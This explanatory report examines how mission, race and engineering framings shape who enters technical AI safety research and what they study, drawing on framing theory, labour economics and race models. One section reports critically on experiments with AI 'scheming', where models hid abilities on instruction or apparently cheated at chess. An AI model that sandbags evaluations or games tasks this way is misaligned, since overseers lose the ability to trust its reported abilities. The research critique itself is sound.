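# How framing and mission motivation affect who does technical AI safety research and what they work on

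## What framing means, and how AI safety research has been framed

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to limit the harm when they do not. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, examine the inner workings of neural networks, and design training methods and safeguards. Lawyers and policy analysts also work on AI risk, but their work is mostly called AI governance.

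People who recruit for AI safety research can describe it as a way to prevent a catastrophe, as a job that someone must finish before a rival or a deadline, or as an ordinary part of building systems that function. Their choice might affect who joins, which problems those people pick, and how hard and how well they work. Or it might have very little effect, because salaries, mentors and the supply of workable problems determine those things anyway.

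### The same facts, or different ones

In this report, a frame is a way of presenting a field that emphasises some reasons for doing the work over others. Sociologists took the term mainly from Erving Goffman, who in 1974 used it for the "schemata of interpretation" with which people recognise and label what happens around them. Researchers in several disciplines have since used the term for two rather different things.

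*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) describes two kinds of framing. An equivalence frame puts the same fact in different words, such as saying that two-thirds of people gain from a policy or that one-third lose. An emphasis frame highlights one aspect of a subject over another, such as the moral wrong of homelessness or its cost to the emergency services. In AI safety, equivalence framing would mean telling one group of students that there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and another that there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. Recruiters rarely do this. Instead, one speaker tells students that advanced AI could end human life, and another tells them that current models fail in ways nobody can yet explain. A student could believe either claim without believing the other.

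Suppose more students sign up after the first talk. Its moral appeal may have moved them, or they may have come to believe that the danger is large or that serious people believe in it. The difference doesn't matter to a recruiter who counts only sign-ups, but the two explanations make different predictions. If the students responded to what they heard about the risk, the effect should shrink once everyone has heard it and reverse if people come to think it false. Neither has to happen if they responded to the moral appeal. An experimenter can partly separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same facts, changing only the order, and then asking participants what they believe about the risk.

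Some communication scholars consider this ambiguity reason enough to stop studying emphasis frames. According to Brugman, they object that the effects overlap with agenda setting (a change in which subjects people think about) and priming (a change in which considerations come to mind first). Defenders reply that politicians and journalists do not limit themselves to logically equivalent wordings, so experiments that do are a poor guide to real persuasion. Equivalence frames can also differ in more than wording, since a speaker who chooses "two-thirds gain" hints that she favours the policy. When Brugman and a co-author reviewed framing experiments in political communication in 2018, about nine in ten of the frames were emphasis frames. Predictions based on that research about how people will respond to AI safety pitches therefore have the same ambiguity.

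### Mission, race and engineering

The mission frame presents the work as serving a moral purpose, in this case preventing an AI catastrophe. Often the catastrophe is an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A clear specimen comes from 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Field-building, it tells readers, "is a high-leverage way to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI". (Field-building is deliberate work to bring people into a research field, through courses, fellowships, events and grants. Strictly, then, the sentence recruits recruiters, though the guide gives the same purpose for the research they support.)

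The race frame presents the work as something to finish before a rival or a deadline. The same guide uses this frame when it says that "the AI industry is growing even faster than the field of AI safety", and so the field needs more people as transformative AI approaches. In that version, safety research is racing against AI development, whereas in the version companies tell, developers are racing each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article about the field, caricatures the companies' version in the journalist's own words: the good company must build powerful AI quickly, "before the Bad Guys build it first". Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, is what safety research must outpace in the first version, but it is part of the work in the second.

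The engineering frame presents safety as a normal part of building reliable systems. An advertisement using this frame might read, "Help us find out why our model fails on inputs that weren't in its training data, and fix it." It mentions neither a catastrophe nor a rival. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the best-known attempt to present the whole field this way. It treated safety as a matter of accidents in machine-learning systems.

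Real recruiting material mixes these frames. One 80,000 Hours page presents both a mission and a race, and nobody can tell which of them persuaded a reader who went on to apply. A frame also doesn't determine the motive of the person who responds to it. Prosocial motivation, a willingness to make sacrifices for the benefit of others, belongs to the researcher. Someone worried about human extinction may answer a plain engineering advertisement, and a call to save the world may attract someone who applies because they enjoy hard puzzles.

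### Three outcomes and two ways to get them

A frame could affect who joins the field, which questions researchers choose to work on (problem choice), and the effort or quality of their work. People often cite studies that measure one of these effects as if they had measured another. For example, if a message doubles clicks on a job page, that doesn't show whether it affects the research that follows.

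A real difference in output can come from a selection effect, in which different people join, or a motivation effect, in which the same people work differently once they have joined. Suppose two laboratories look for hidden faults in AI models, and each has ten researchers who find ten faults a year apiece. The first laboratory rewrites its job advertisement around preventing catastrophe, and over the next few years ten new researchers gradually replace the original ten. Five of the newcomers would find ten faults a year at any laboratory. The other five would find fourteen anywhere, but would have ignored the old advertisement. The average rises to twelve because of selection, as nobody has changed how they work. The second laboratory keeps its staff, but its director starts each project by explaining who would suffer if the team missed a fault. The average for the same ten researchers rises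 from ten faults a year to twelve, which is a motivation effect.

From outside, the two laboratories look identical. A little notation shows what an investigator would need in order to tell them apart. Let Y(j, w) be the average output of researchers who joined under frame j and now work under frame w, with M for mission and E for engineering. Then:

Y(M, M) − Y(E, E) = [Y(M, E) − Y(E, E)] + [Y(M, M) − Y(M, E)]

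The first bracket is the selection effect and the second is the motivation effect. Comparing a mission-driven laboratory with an ordinary one gives only their sum, the left-hand side. Separating them requires observing Y(M, E), the outcome for people who answered a mission advertisement and then worked without the mission talk. Even then, the split is not unique if the people a mission attracts are also those a mission talk motivates most, because using the other mixed group, Y(E, M), gives different numbers for the two brackets.

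A director can use a motivation effect on existing staff, whereas a selection effect works only while there are suitable outsiders left to attract. The field as a whole gains nothing from selection if the new hires would have done equally good safety work at another laboratory. A pitch that inspires one applicant may also put off another who is just as able, and the data won't record the one who was put off. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard the existential-risk community with the suspicion they would feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

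### What movements do with frames

Sociologists have studied framing mostly in political movements. Benford and Snow (2000) review that work in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* and organize it around three tasks they described in 1988. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act. The first two can produce agreement without action, as with the many people who accept that AI risk is real but carry on with their jobs.

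Case studies suggest that once a movement has settled on the cause of a problem, only some solutions still look reasonable. But people who agree that a problem exists may disagree about its cause. Peace groups in the 1980s fought bitterly over whether to blame the nuclear threat on runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers. The same kind of disagreement could arise in AI safety. If the danger comes from training methods that give machines the wrong goals, the remedy is technical research. If it comes from companies rushing, a law may help more than a better training method, and a recruit who accepts that diagnosis may reasonably conclude that technical research is the wrong career.

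Benford broke motivational framing down further by studying the American campaign for nuclear disarmament. Activists there talked about severity (how bad the threat was), urgency (how soon it would arrive), efficacy (whether action could work) and propriety (whether one had a duty to act). The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they felt that their actions would help, and they made up for it by talking about duty. In these terms, the mission frame for AI safety emphasizes severity and duty, the race frame urgency, and the engineering frame efficacy, since it offers recruits a problem that looks solvable. If the disarmament pattern carries over, the most alarming pitch could weaken the confidence of the people who deliver it. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the finding comes from one movement, with no comparison group. Benford and Snow ask for research on how much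 each of these vocabularies affects participation.

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, argue that scientific fields change in ways that resemble protest campaigns. They describe organised, collective efforts to promote research programmes that go against what most people in a discipline expect. They propose that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status figures are unhappy with the direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed when it can get money, jobs and prestige, and when it has places where its members can spend time with possible recruits. Their last proposition, which bears most directly on framing, is that success depends on whether participants present their ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of people already in the field.

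On this account, how well a frame works depends on its audience. A warning about extinction may resonate with philosophers who worry about the long-term future but not with machine-learning researchers who worry about whether their models generalise. The engineering frame plays down whatever made the programme contentious, apparently to appeal to these researchers. That could be a problem if people who join because of an interest in reliability study only reliability.

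The theory also lists framing beside three other conditions without ranking them, so framing might matter very little compared with money, jobs and places to meet. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview published by one of the oldest AI safety organisations, describes the propositions as a starting point, not the result of a comprehensive analysis. Frickel, whose own research includes a history of genetic toxicology, agreed that the evidence was thin. He said that case studies give rich detail about a single movement but little that generalises, and he wanted explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries. He was more confident that good ideas need champions who build networks and alliances for them.

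In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) discusses two kinds of measures for getting people who already build AI systems to choose designs that are safe and good for society. Extrinsic measures constrain or reward developers from outside, such as regulations that forbid a design or incentives that favour a better one. These measures are based on the assumption that developers would rather do something else, so they generally need monitoring and penalties. Intrinsic measures make developers want to build beneficial AI. Baum counts framing among them, along with social norms, respected messengers and stigma against harmful designs.

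Extrinsic and intrinsic measures interact. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their pets mostly work with almost no enforcement because owners accept them, but a ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burnt flags because burning one would become a protest against the ban. Baum concludes that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones and can decide whether the extrinsic ones succeed. But his examples come from outside AI because there was so little research on AI developers, and the paper is better read as a reason to study their psychology than as a finding about it. His distinction is also separate from the one between selection and motivation, since either a salary or a message can attract new people or motivate those already in the field.

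### From one institute to a field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent safety researchers credit his writings on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction with helping to bring them into the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into material for them. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which gave the subject a base in a leading university. Most academics still avoided the field, which David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says they regarded as "very fringe" until quite recently.

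Companies also hired safety researchers. From the early 2010s DeepMind, and later OpenAI, gave them more computing power and research time than universities could. Around 2022, as both firms turned to commercial products, they tightened control over what staff could publish. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research were funded largely by donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The movement also became a recruiting channel for the field. By Transformer's count, the movement's best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Governments entered the field last, with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and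 Innovation.

This history left a close-knit community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and co-authors, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and described tight networks, shared jargon and a risk of groupthink. The community is also sharply separated from AI ethics, which deals more with fairness and present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that over 80 percent of collaborations in a sample of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences stayed within either safety or ethics.

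The size of the field depends on what one counts. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, including policy staff. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), AI safety papers at the conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences were also growing, so the share of papers is a fairer measure, and it rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent. The count rose sharply from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous. Even 80,000 Hours, which believes strongly in recruitment, attributes part of the field's growth to excitement over language models, so the growth alone is poor evidence that any particular pitch worked. Many of the people who wrote these papers probably never thought of themselves as joining a movement.

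Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, compared with about 300 people for all other kinds of role. Not all of them will stay, but the intake is larger than most estimates of how many people worked in the field full-time a few years ago.

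## The case for presenting safety research as a mission

Organisations that do AI safety research compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. According to Transformer, the average PhD stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. People who favour presenting the research as a mission argue that universities and non-profits will lose if they compete on pay. They expect recruiters who say plainly that the research may help prevent a catastrophe to attract people who accept less money, stay when better offers arrive, and choose problems for their importance.

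### Wages, motives and outside offers

The claim about pay comes down to a comparison that every candidate makes. She joins if

w + v ≥ u

where w is the wage, v is the value she places on the work itself, expressed in money, and u is her best outside offer. A frame can't change the wage or the outside offer, but it might change v.

Suppose a hundred candidates each have an outside offer of 140. Ten are believers, who value the work itself at 50 on top of the wage when a recruiter presents it as a mission and at 30 when he presents it as engineering. The other ninety find talk of catastrophe off-putting, and value the work at −20 under the mission frame and 5 under the engineering frame. At a wage of 100, the ten believers accept under the mission frame (100 + 50 = 150), and nobody accepts under the engineering frame, since even a believer gets only 130. At a wage of 138, only the believers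 accept under the mission frame, but all hundred candidates accept under the engineering frame, because the other ninety now get 143.

| Wage | Recruits under the mission frame | Recruits under the engineering frame |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 to 109 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 to 134 | 10 | 10 |
| 135 to 159 | 10 | 100 |
| 160 or more | 100 | 100 |

In this example, the better frame depends on the budget. A small non-profit that can pay 100 needs the mission frame, whereas a company that pays 138 recruits ninety fewer people if it uses that frame. The numbers are invented. Advocates of the engineering frame claim that talk of extinction puts researchers off, but others dispute this.

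Advocates of the mission frame can defend it even at 138. The ninety are only 3 better off than they would be elsewhere, so a rival who offers 144 can hire them all. A believer who joined under the mission frame gets 188 and can ignore that offer. Extra applicants also help only if somebody has room for them. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen roughly twentyfold over three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. A programme like that can fill its places under either frame, so it should care more about who applies than about how many do.

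Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), built a fuller version of this comparison, in which workers also decide how hard to work. A worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. Effort costs her e²/2. She receives a fixed wage w, a bonus b if the project succeeds, and a private satisfaction θ from success if she cares about the organisation's mission. She joins if

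e(b + θ) + w − e²/2 ≥ u

Once she has joined, her best choice of effort is e = b + θ. A unit of conviction therefore produces as much effort as a unit of bonus, at no cost to the employer.

If outside offers are poor, an employer who values success at π does best by paying a worker who values it at θ a bonus of (π − θ)/2, or no bonus if θ is greater than π. With π = 0.5, a worker whose θ is 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. A worker whose θ is 0.3 is cheaper and more productive, since she gets a bonus of 0.1 and succeeds 40 percent of the time.

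If outside offers are good, the employer has to pay a bonus of √(2(u − w)) − θ to get the worker to join. Her effort is then √(2(u − w)), which does not depend on θ, so conviction still lowers her pay but no longer raises her effort. This is a problem for the mission view because many AI researchers have excellent outside offers. The theory gives good support to the claim that a mission lets employers pay less, but much weaker support to the claim that it makes their staff work harder.

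Besley and Ghatak also assume that all workers are equally able and that each worker's motivation is fixed. In their model, a frame could therefore have only a selection effect, by showing workers which organisations share their mission. The mission-driven organisations with the best-matched staff should have the highest effort and the lowest bonuses, so an observer could wrongly conclude that bonuses reduce effort.

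### What scientists give up to do science

The best-known evidence that researchers accept less pay for work they value comes from biology. Such evidence is hard to get because firms that let scientists pursue and publish their own research may also hire the strongest candidates, who can earn high salaries anywhere. A simple comparison of firms could therefore make research freedom appear to come with higher pay.

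Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), avoided this problem by collecting the job offers that postdoctoral biologists received before they accepted one, so that he could compare several offers to the same person. A strong candidate might have an offer of 120 from a firm that forbids publishing and 100 from one that allows it, while a weaker candidate has offers of 85 and 70. For each candidate, the job that allows publishing pays less, even though the strong candidate's pays more than either of the weaker candidate's offers. Stern found this pattern in his data. It held when he looked only at non-academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. He has since estimated that biotech jobs that let scientists publish pay about 20 to 25 percent less.

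That is a large sacrifice, but the biologists made it for freedom and recognition. A scientist who didn't care about curing disease might have given up as much salary. Stern's result shows that researchers trade money for other features of a job, as the joining condition requires, but it doesn't show that a moral purpose is one of those features.

Scientists also differ widely in what they would give up. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing for nothing. Those who valued it mainly as a way to advance knowledge wanted more compensation for giving it up than those who valued it mainly for their careers, and abler scientists wanted more than others. This difference in motives is closer to the evidence the mission view needs, but these were survey answers, and no one had to accept a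 lower salary.

If AI safety researchers are similar, companies that restrict publication should have to pay extra to hire the most committed and able of them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". Non-profits that let their staff publish freely may therefore have a recruiting advantage that doesn't depend on researchers' concern about catastrophe.

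### How the mission reaches recruits

People can join a mission only if they hear about it. In their ethnography of the AI safety community, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors examined career advice, safety papers, forums, forecasts and prizes, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work. Career advisers tell students that the problem needs them. Forecasts estimate when the danger will arrive, papers show newcomers what the work involves, and prizes let outsiders try a problem before changing jobs.

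Ahmed and her co-authors illustrate the route with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about how to do the most good, and decides to spend her career on risks from AI. Then she takes a job at a technology company, where she builds large language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. A field-builder who counts everyone who enters AI because of the mission would count her as a success, even though her job is to make AI systems more capable.

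The study describes how a community works, so it can't show how many people would have joined without these channels. It does suggest a problem with the evidence recruits receive. In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes a community that keeps reproducing its own urgency. If the career adviser, the forecaster and the prize judge all accepted the same argument from the same few writers, a newcomer who hears it from each of them may think three people have checked it independently. Their agreement is then weaker evidence for the argument than it seems, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

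### Choosing problems by importance

Advocates also expect people who join for a mission to go where they can do the most good. Effective altruists have a method for deciding where that is. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) explain in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that the movement's organisations typically rank causes by importance (how large the problem is), tractability (whether anyone can make progress on it) and neglectedness (how much effort others already put in).

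An additional researcher can do much more good on a neglected problem than on a crowded one. Suppose that solving either of two problems would be worth 1,000 units of good, and that doubling the number of researchers on either would solve 5 percent of it. Ten people work on one problem and a thousand on the other. An additional researcher increases the small group by a tenth, which solves about 0.5 percent of its problem and is worth 5 units. Joining the large group would increase it by a thousandth, which is worth 0.05 units. Someone who follows this reasoning would choose the neglected problem even if it offered fewer jobs and citations, which is what proponents of the mission view hope for.

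The method has led many effective altruist organisations to shift their attention from global poverty to AI risk. But people have to supply the inputs, and they disagree about them. Specialists coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish these diseases from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. But when Max Dalton, later director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, assessed research on neglected diseases, he included all three because they were also underfunded compared with other diseases. One effective altruist interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues said that expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". AI safety has even less data than tropical medicine, so two equally devoted researchers could rank its problems in opposite orders.

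Conservation biology is a precedent for a science with an openly moral purpose. In his 1985 essay *What Is Conservation Biology?*, Michael Soulé called it a crisis discipline, in which people often have to act before they know all the facts. He listed value judgements among its foundations, such as that the diversity of organisms is good. The field later gained a professional society, journals and degree programmes, so a mission evidently doesn't prevent a field from becoming respectable. It is less clear whether the mission drew people in. American law had protected endangered species since 1973, which created work for biologists who could say what a species needed to survive. Biologists could also count the species that were disappearing, whereas recruits to AI safety have to rely more on argument because nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way.

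### Who stays and who leaves

AI companies say that a mission keeps their staff from leaving. In 2025, when Meta was offering AI researchers enormous pay packages, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many of his employees had turned Meta down. He argued that Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, which money can't buy. Figures published that year by SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers, partly support his claim. About 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

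The retention gap between Anthropic and Meta is large, but the mission is only one possible explanation. DeepMind, which has publicly emphasized scientific discovery more, nearly matches Anthropic's retention, while OpenAI has always had a stated mission to benefit humanity and keeps far fewer people. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly, which gave staff a financial reason to stay. A better test would compare safety researchers with other engineers at the same company who hold the same shares.

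The joining condition also determines whether people stay. A believer who earns 100 and values the work at 50 is 10 better off than she would be elsewhere. If she loses some faith in the organisation and values the work at only 35, she leaves. At a salary of 138, she would stay until that value fell below 2. An employer who saves money by relying on the mission therefore depends on staff continuing to believe in it. Besley and Ghatak similarly argue that managers who divert an organisation from its purpose ("mission drift") demotivate the people who joined for it. This is one reason to have trustees who protect that purpose.

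Some of the best-known departures from OpenAI fit this account. Jan Leike, who co-led its team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the same spring, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 for a comparable reason. These people explained themselves in public, so they are not a fair sample of everyone who resigns. A devoted researcher can also leave a company without leaving the field. Leike soon took up similar work at Anthropic, so his resignation was not obviously a loss to AI safety.

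### Insularity and speed

People who think a catastrophe may be only a few years away have little patience with slow institutions. Many AI safety researchers post their results on forums such as LessWrong, hire people they know, and take money from a small circle of funders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

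Critics reply that this speed leads to weak scrutiny and too little variety in the community's work. Their main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to the subject reinvent existing methods. If the critics are right, the mission has led people to work on problems that their friends and funders like rather than on neglected ones.

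The need for speed only partly justifies safety researchers' reluctance to publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. David Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't, and heard three common answers: they were too busy and nobody wanted to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Only the first has much to do with urgency. Safety researchers could also avoid delay by posting a paper online at once and sending it for review afterwards, as most machine-learning researchers already do.

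The mission frame probably isn't the main cause of the field's insularity either. Most academics avoided the subject, so those who cared about it had to build their own institutions. Recruiting with the engineering frame might have met less hostility, but the field would still have had few experts and few funders.

### Motivated reasoning

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers who joined the field to prevent a catastrophe may be too ready to see signs of one. They are writing about research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't want. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously, but they criticize the research for resembling attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

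Those attempts began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers raised her like a child and recorded her most impressive moments, but they didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs of repeated begging for an orange. After Terrace published, funders withdrew from the field.

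Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the scheming literature up to mid-2025. In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. The researchers presented this as a warning that models could hide their abilities from evaluators, but a model that simply follows instructions would also be expected to do this. In another experiment, researchers reported that models cheated at chess, but they counted unexpected moves as cheating, and those might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues add that most of these papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that very powerful AI was near.

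Defenders of this research reply that a single demonstration can prove that a failure is possible, even if it can't show how common the failure is. That is a fair defence of a paper that claims only possibility, but it doesn't justify claims, in the paper or in news coverage of it, about what models tend to do.

The comparison is good evidence that the field needed better controls, but weaker evidence against the mission frame. The ape researchers also wanted fame, as people without a mission do. Companies have biases in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar there than claims about its dangers. Terrace started as an enthusiast who hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees, but he still found the error once he had recorded and counted everything. An experimenter could measure the bias directly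 by giving the same transcripts to researchers inside and outside the safety community, without saying which came from a control condition, and comparing how often each group reports scheming.

### Devoted workers

If a mission makes people accept less pay, employers can take advantage of them. In the example above, an employer who knows that a believer values the work at 50 can cut her wage to 90 and she will still join, so the employer gets all the benefit of her devotion.

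Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, studied this kind of devotion among American zookeepers, many of whom regarded their work as a calling. *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, a BYU News article from Thompson's university, lists the drawbacks of this sense of calling as low pay, lost personal time, uncomfortable and sometimes dangerous work, and a feeling of moral duty. But zookeepers with a calling were also more satisfied and found more meaning in their work.

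Advocates of the mission frame can argue that a researcher who knowingly gives up money for work she values has made a reasonable choice, much like someone who donates to charity. That argument fails if a recruiter exaggerates the danger, or how much one more researcher can do about it, because the researcher has then given up part of her salary for something she didn't receive. Low pay also excludes people who share the mission but have debts or children to support, so an employer who relies on devotion selects partly for private wealth. Paying mission-motivated researchers more than the minimum they would accept reduces both problems, but gives up some of the savings that made the mission frame attractive to an employer with little money.

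## The case for presenting it as a race

People take hard jobs for less money to beat a rival, meet a deadline or keep their country ahead, as well as out of worry about a catastrophe. Some of them find appeals to the future of humanity vague or embarrassing, and recruiters who present AI safety research as a race hope to hire them. These recruiters may also hope for bigger budgets, since governments and companies spend heavily to avoid losing.

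Recruiters use "race" to mean a contest between states, a contest between companies, or the attempt to make safety research keep up with AI progress. A six-month delay would look like a defeat in either contest, but it would give safety researchers six more months to work.

### Between states

The best-known case for a national race is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought the survival of the free world depended on staying ahead of China, and he expected the American government to take charge of the work. But he also wrote that controlling such systems was an unsolved problem that could end in catastrophe. On his account, safety research is part of winning the race, because a country wouldn't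 benefit from superintelligence it couldn't control.

He also told readers that they might personally be needed. Axios' summary of the essay, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes him as saying that there is "no crack team coming to handle this" and that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is about to happen. This appeal could persuade a reader who has never cared about effective altruism.

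The strongest argument for this frame is that states have far more money than the donors who fund most independent safety research. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. The 2025 executive order that set up the Genesis Mission, an American programme for using AI in science, compared it to the Manhattan Project. But neither is mainly a safety programme. A government that pays to win a race may spend the money on capabilities research and treat testing as a delay. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, saying that "every month counts".

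Presenting the work as a national race may also put off many of the people recruiters want. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers got their undergraduate degrees in China. Some of those who now work in America could reasonably take a call to beat China as a sign that their employer will distrust them. Nobody appears to have measured how many would stay away.

### Between companies

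Safety-minded developers say they have to stay at the frontier, where the most capable models are, to influence how the industry behaves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the fullest recent version of this argument. In the strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy it so as not to lose them. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

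Recruitment is central to this account. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". If he is right, safety researchers can make a rival laboratory more responsible by turning down its offer and explaining why.

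His evidence is his recollection of what new employees told him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name the practices that Anthropic admires. Rivals could therefore overestimate how much those practices matter to applicants. It would be better to survey candidates anonymously about their reasons after they have chosen an employer.

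Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the field, so whether the strategy makes sense depends on how large that effect is. Suppose a careful company would have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if it built the first very powerful system, and a careless company would have a 20 percent chance. If the careful company has only a 10 percent chance of getting there first, the overall risk is 18.5 percent. If it competes hard and raises that chance to 50 percent, the risk falls to 12.5 percent. But competing hard also gives everyone less time to prepare. If the lost time adds more than 6 percentage points to each company's risk, competing increases the overall risk. Nobody knows the real numbers. Mowshowitz thinks the tradeoff is a bad one because he considers even Anthropic's precautions inadequate.

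### Between safety research and AI progress

In the third kind of race, researchers try to solve safety problems before developers build the systems that need the solutions. This version doesn't require anyone to dislike China or a competing company. Safety researchers are all on the same side, so they have no reason to hide results from one another, and a recruit can contribute as well from a university as from a frontier developer.

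A deadline can also make a strong case for joining now. Imagine a problem that takes 40 researcher-years to solve. Ten researchers would finish in four years. If developers will need the answer in three, the ten will be ten researcher-years short, and four more people would have to start today to make up the difference. If newcomers need two years of training, the team needs ten of them, because each can then contribute only one year of work. (This assumes that researchers can divide the problem cleanly, which they often can't.)

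The same reasoning gives some people grounds to stay out of the field. A student who won't finish her training for five years can't contribute to a problem with a three-year deadline, and might sensibly choose a different career. A recruiter who names a date also risks losing credibility when the date passes. The disarmament activists in Benford's study felt less effective the more they stressed urgency, which suggests another drawback, although the evidence from that one movement is thin.

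### Trading safety for speed

Critics of the race frame worry more about how people behave once they believe they are racing than about who the frame attracts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard formal model, in which n teams each try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

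A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up prefers to overtake if

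s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With the same lead, the chance rises to 80 percent if enmity is 1 and falls to zero if enmity is 0.2.

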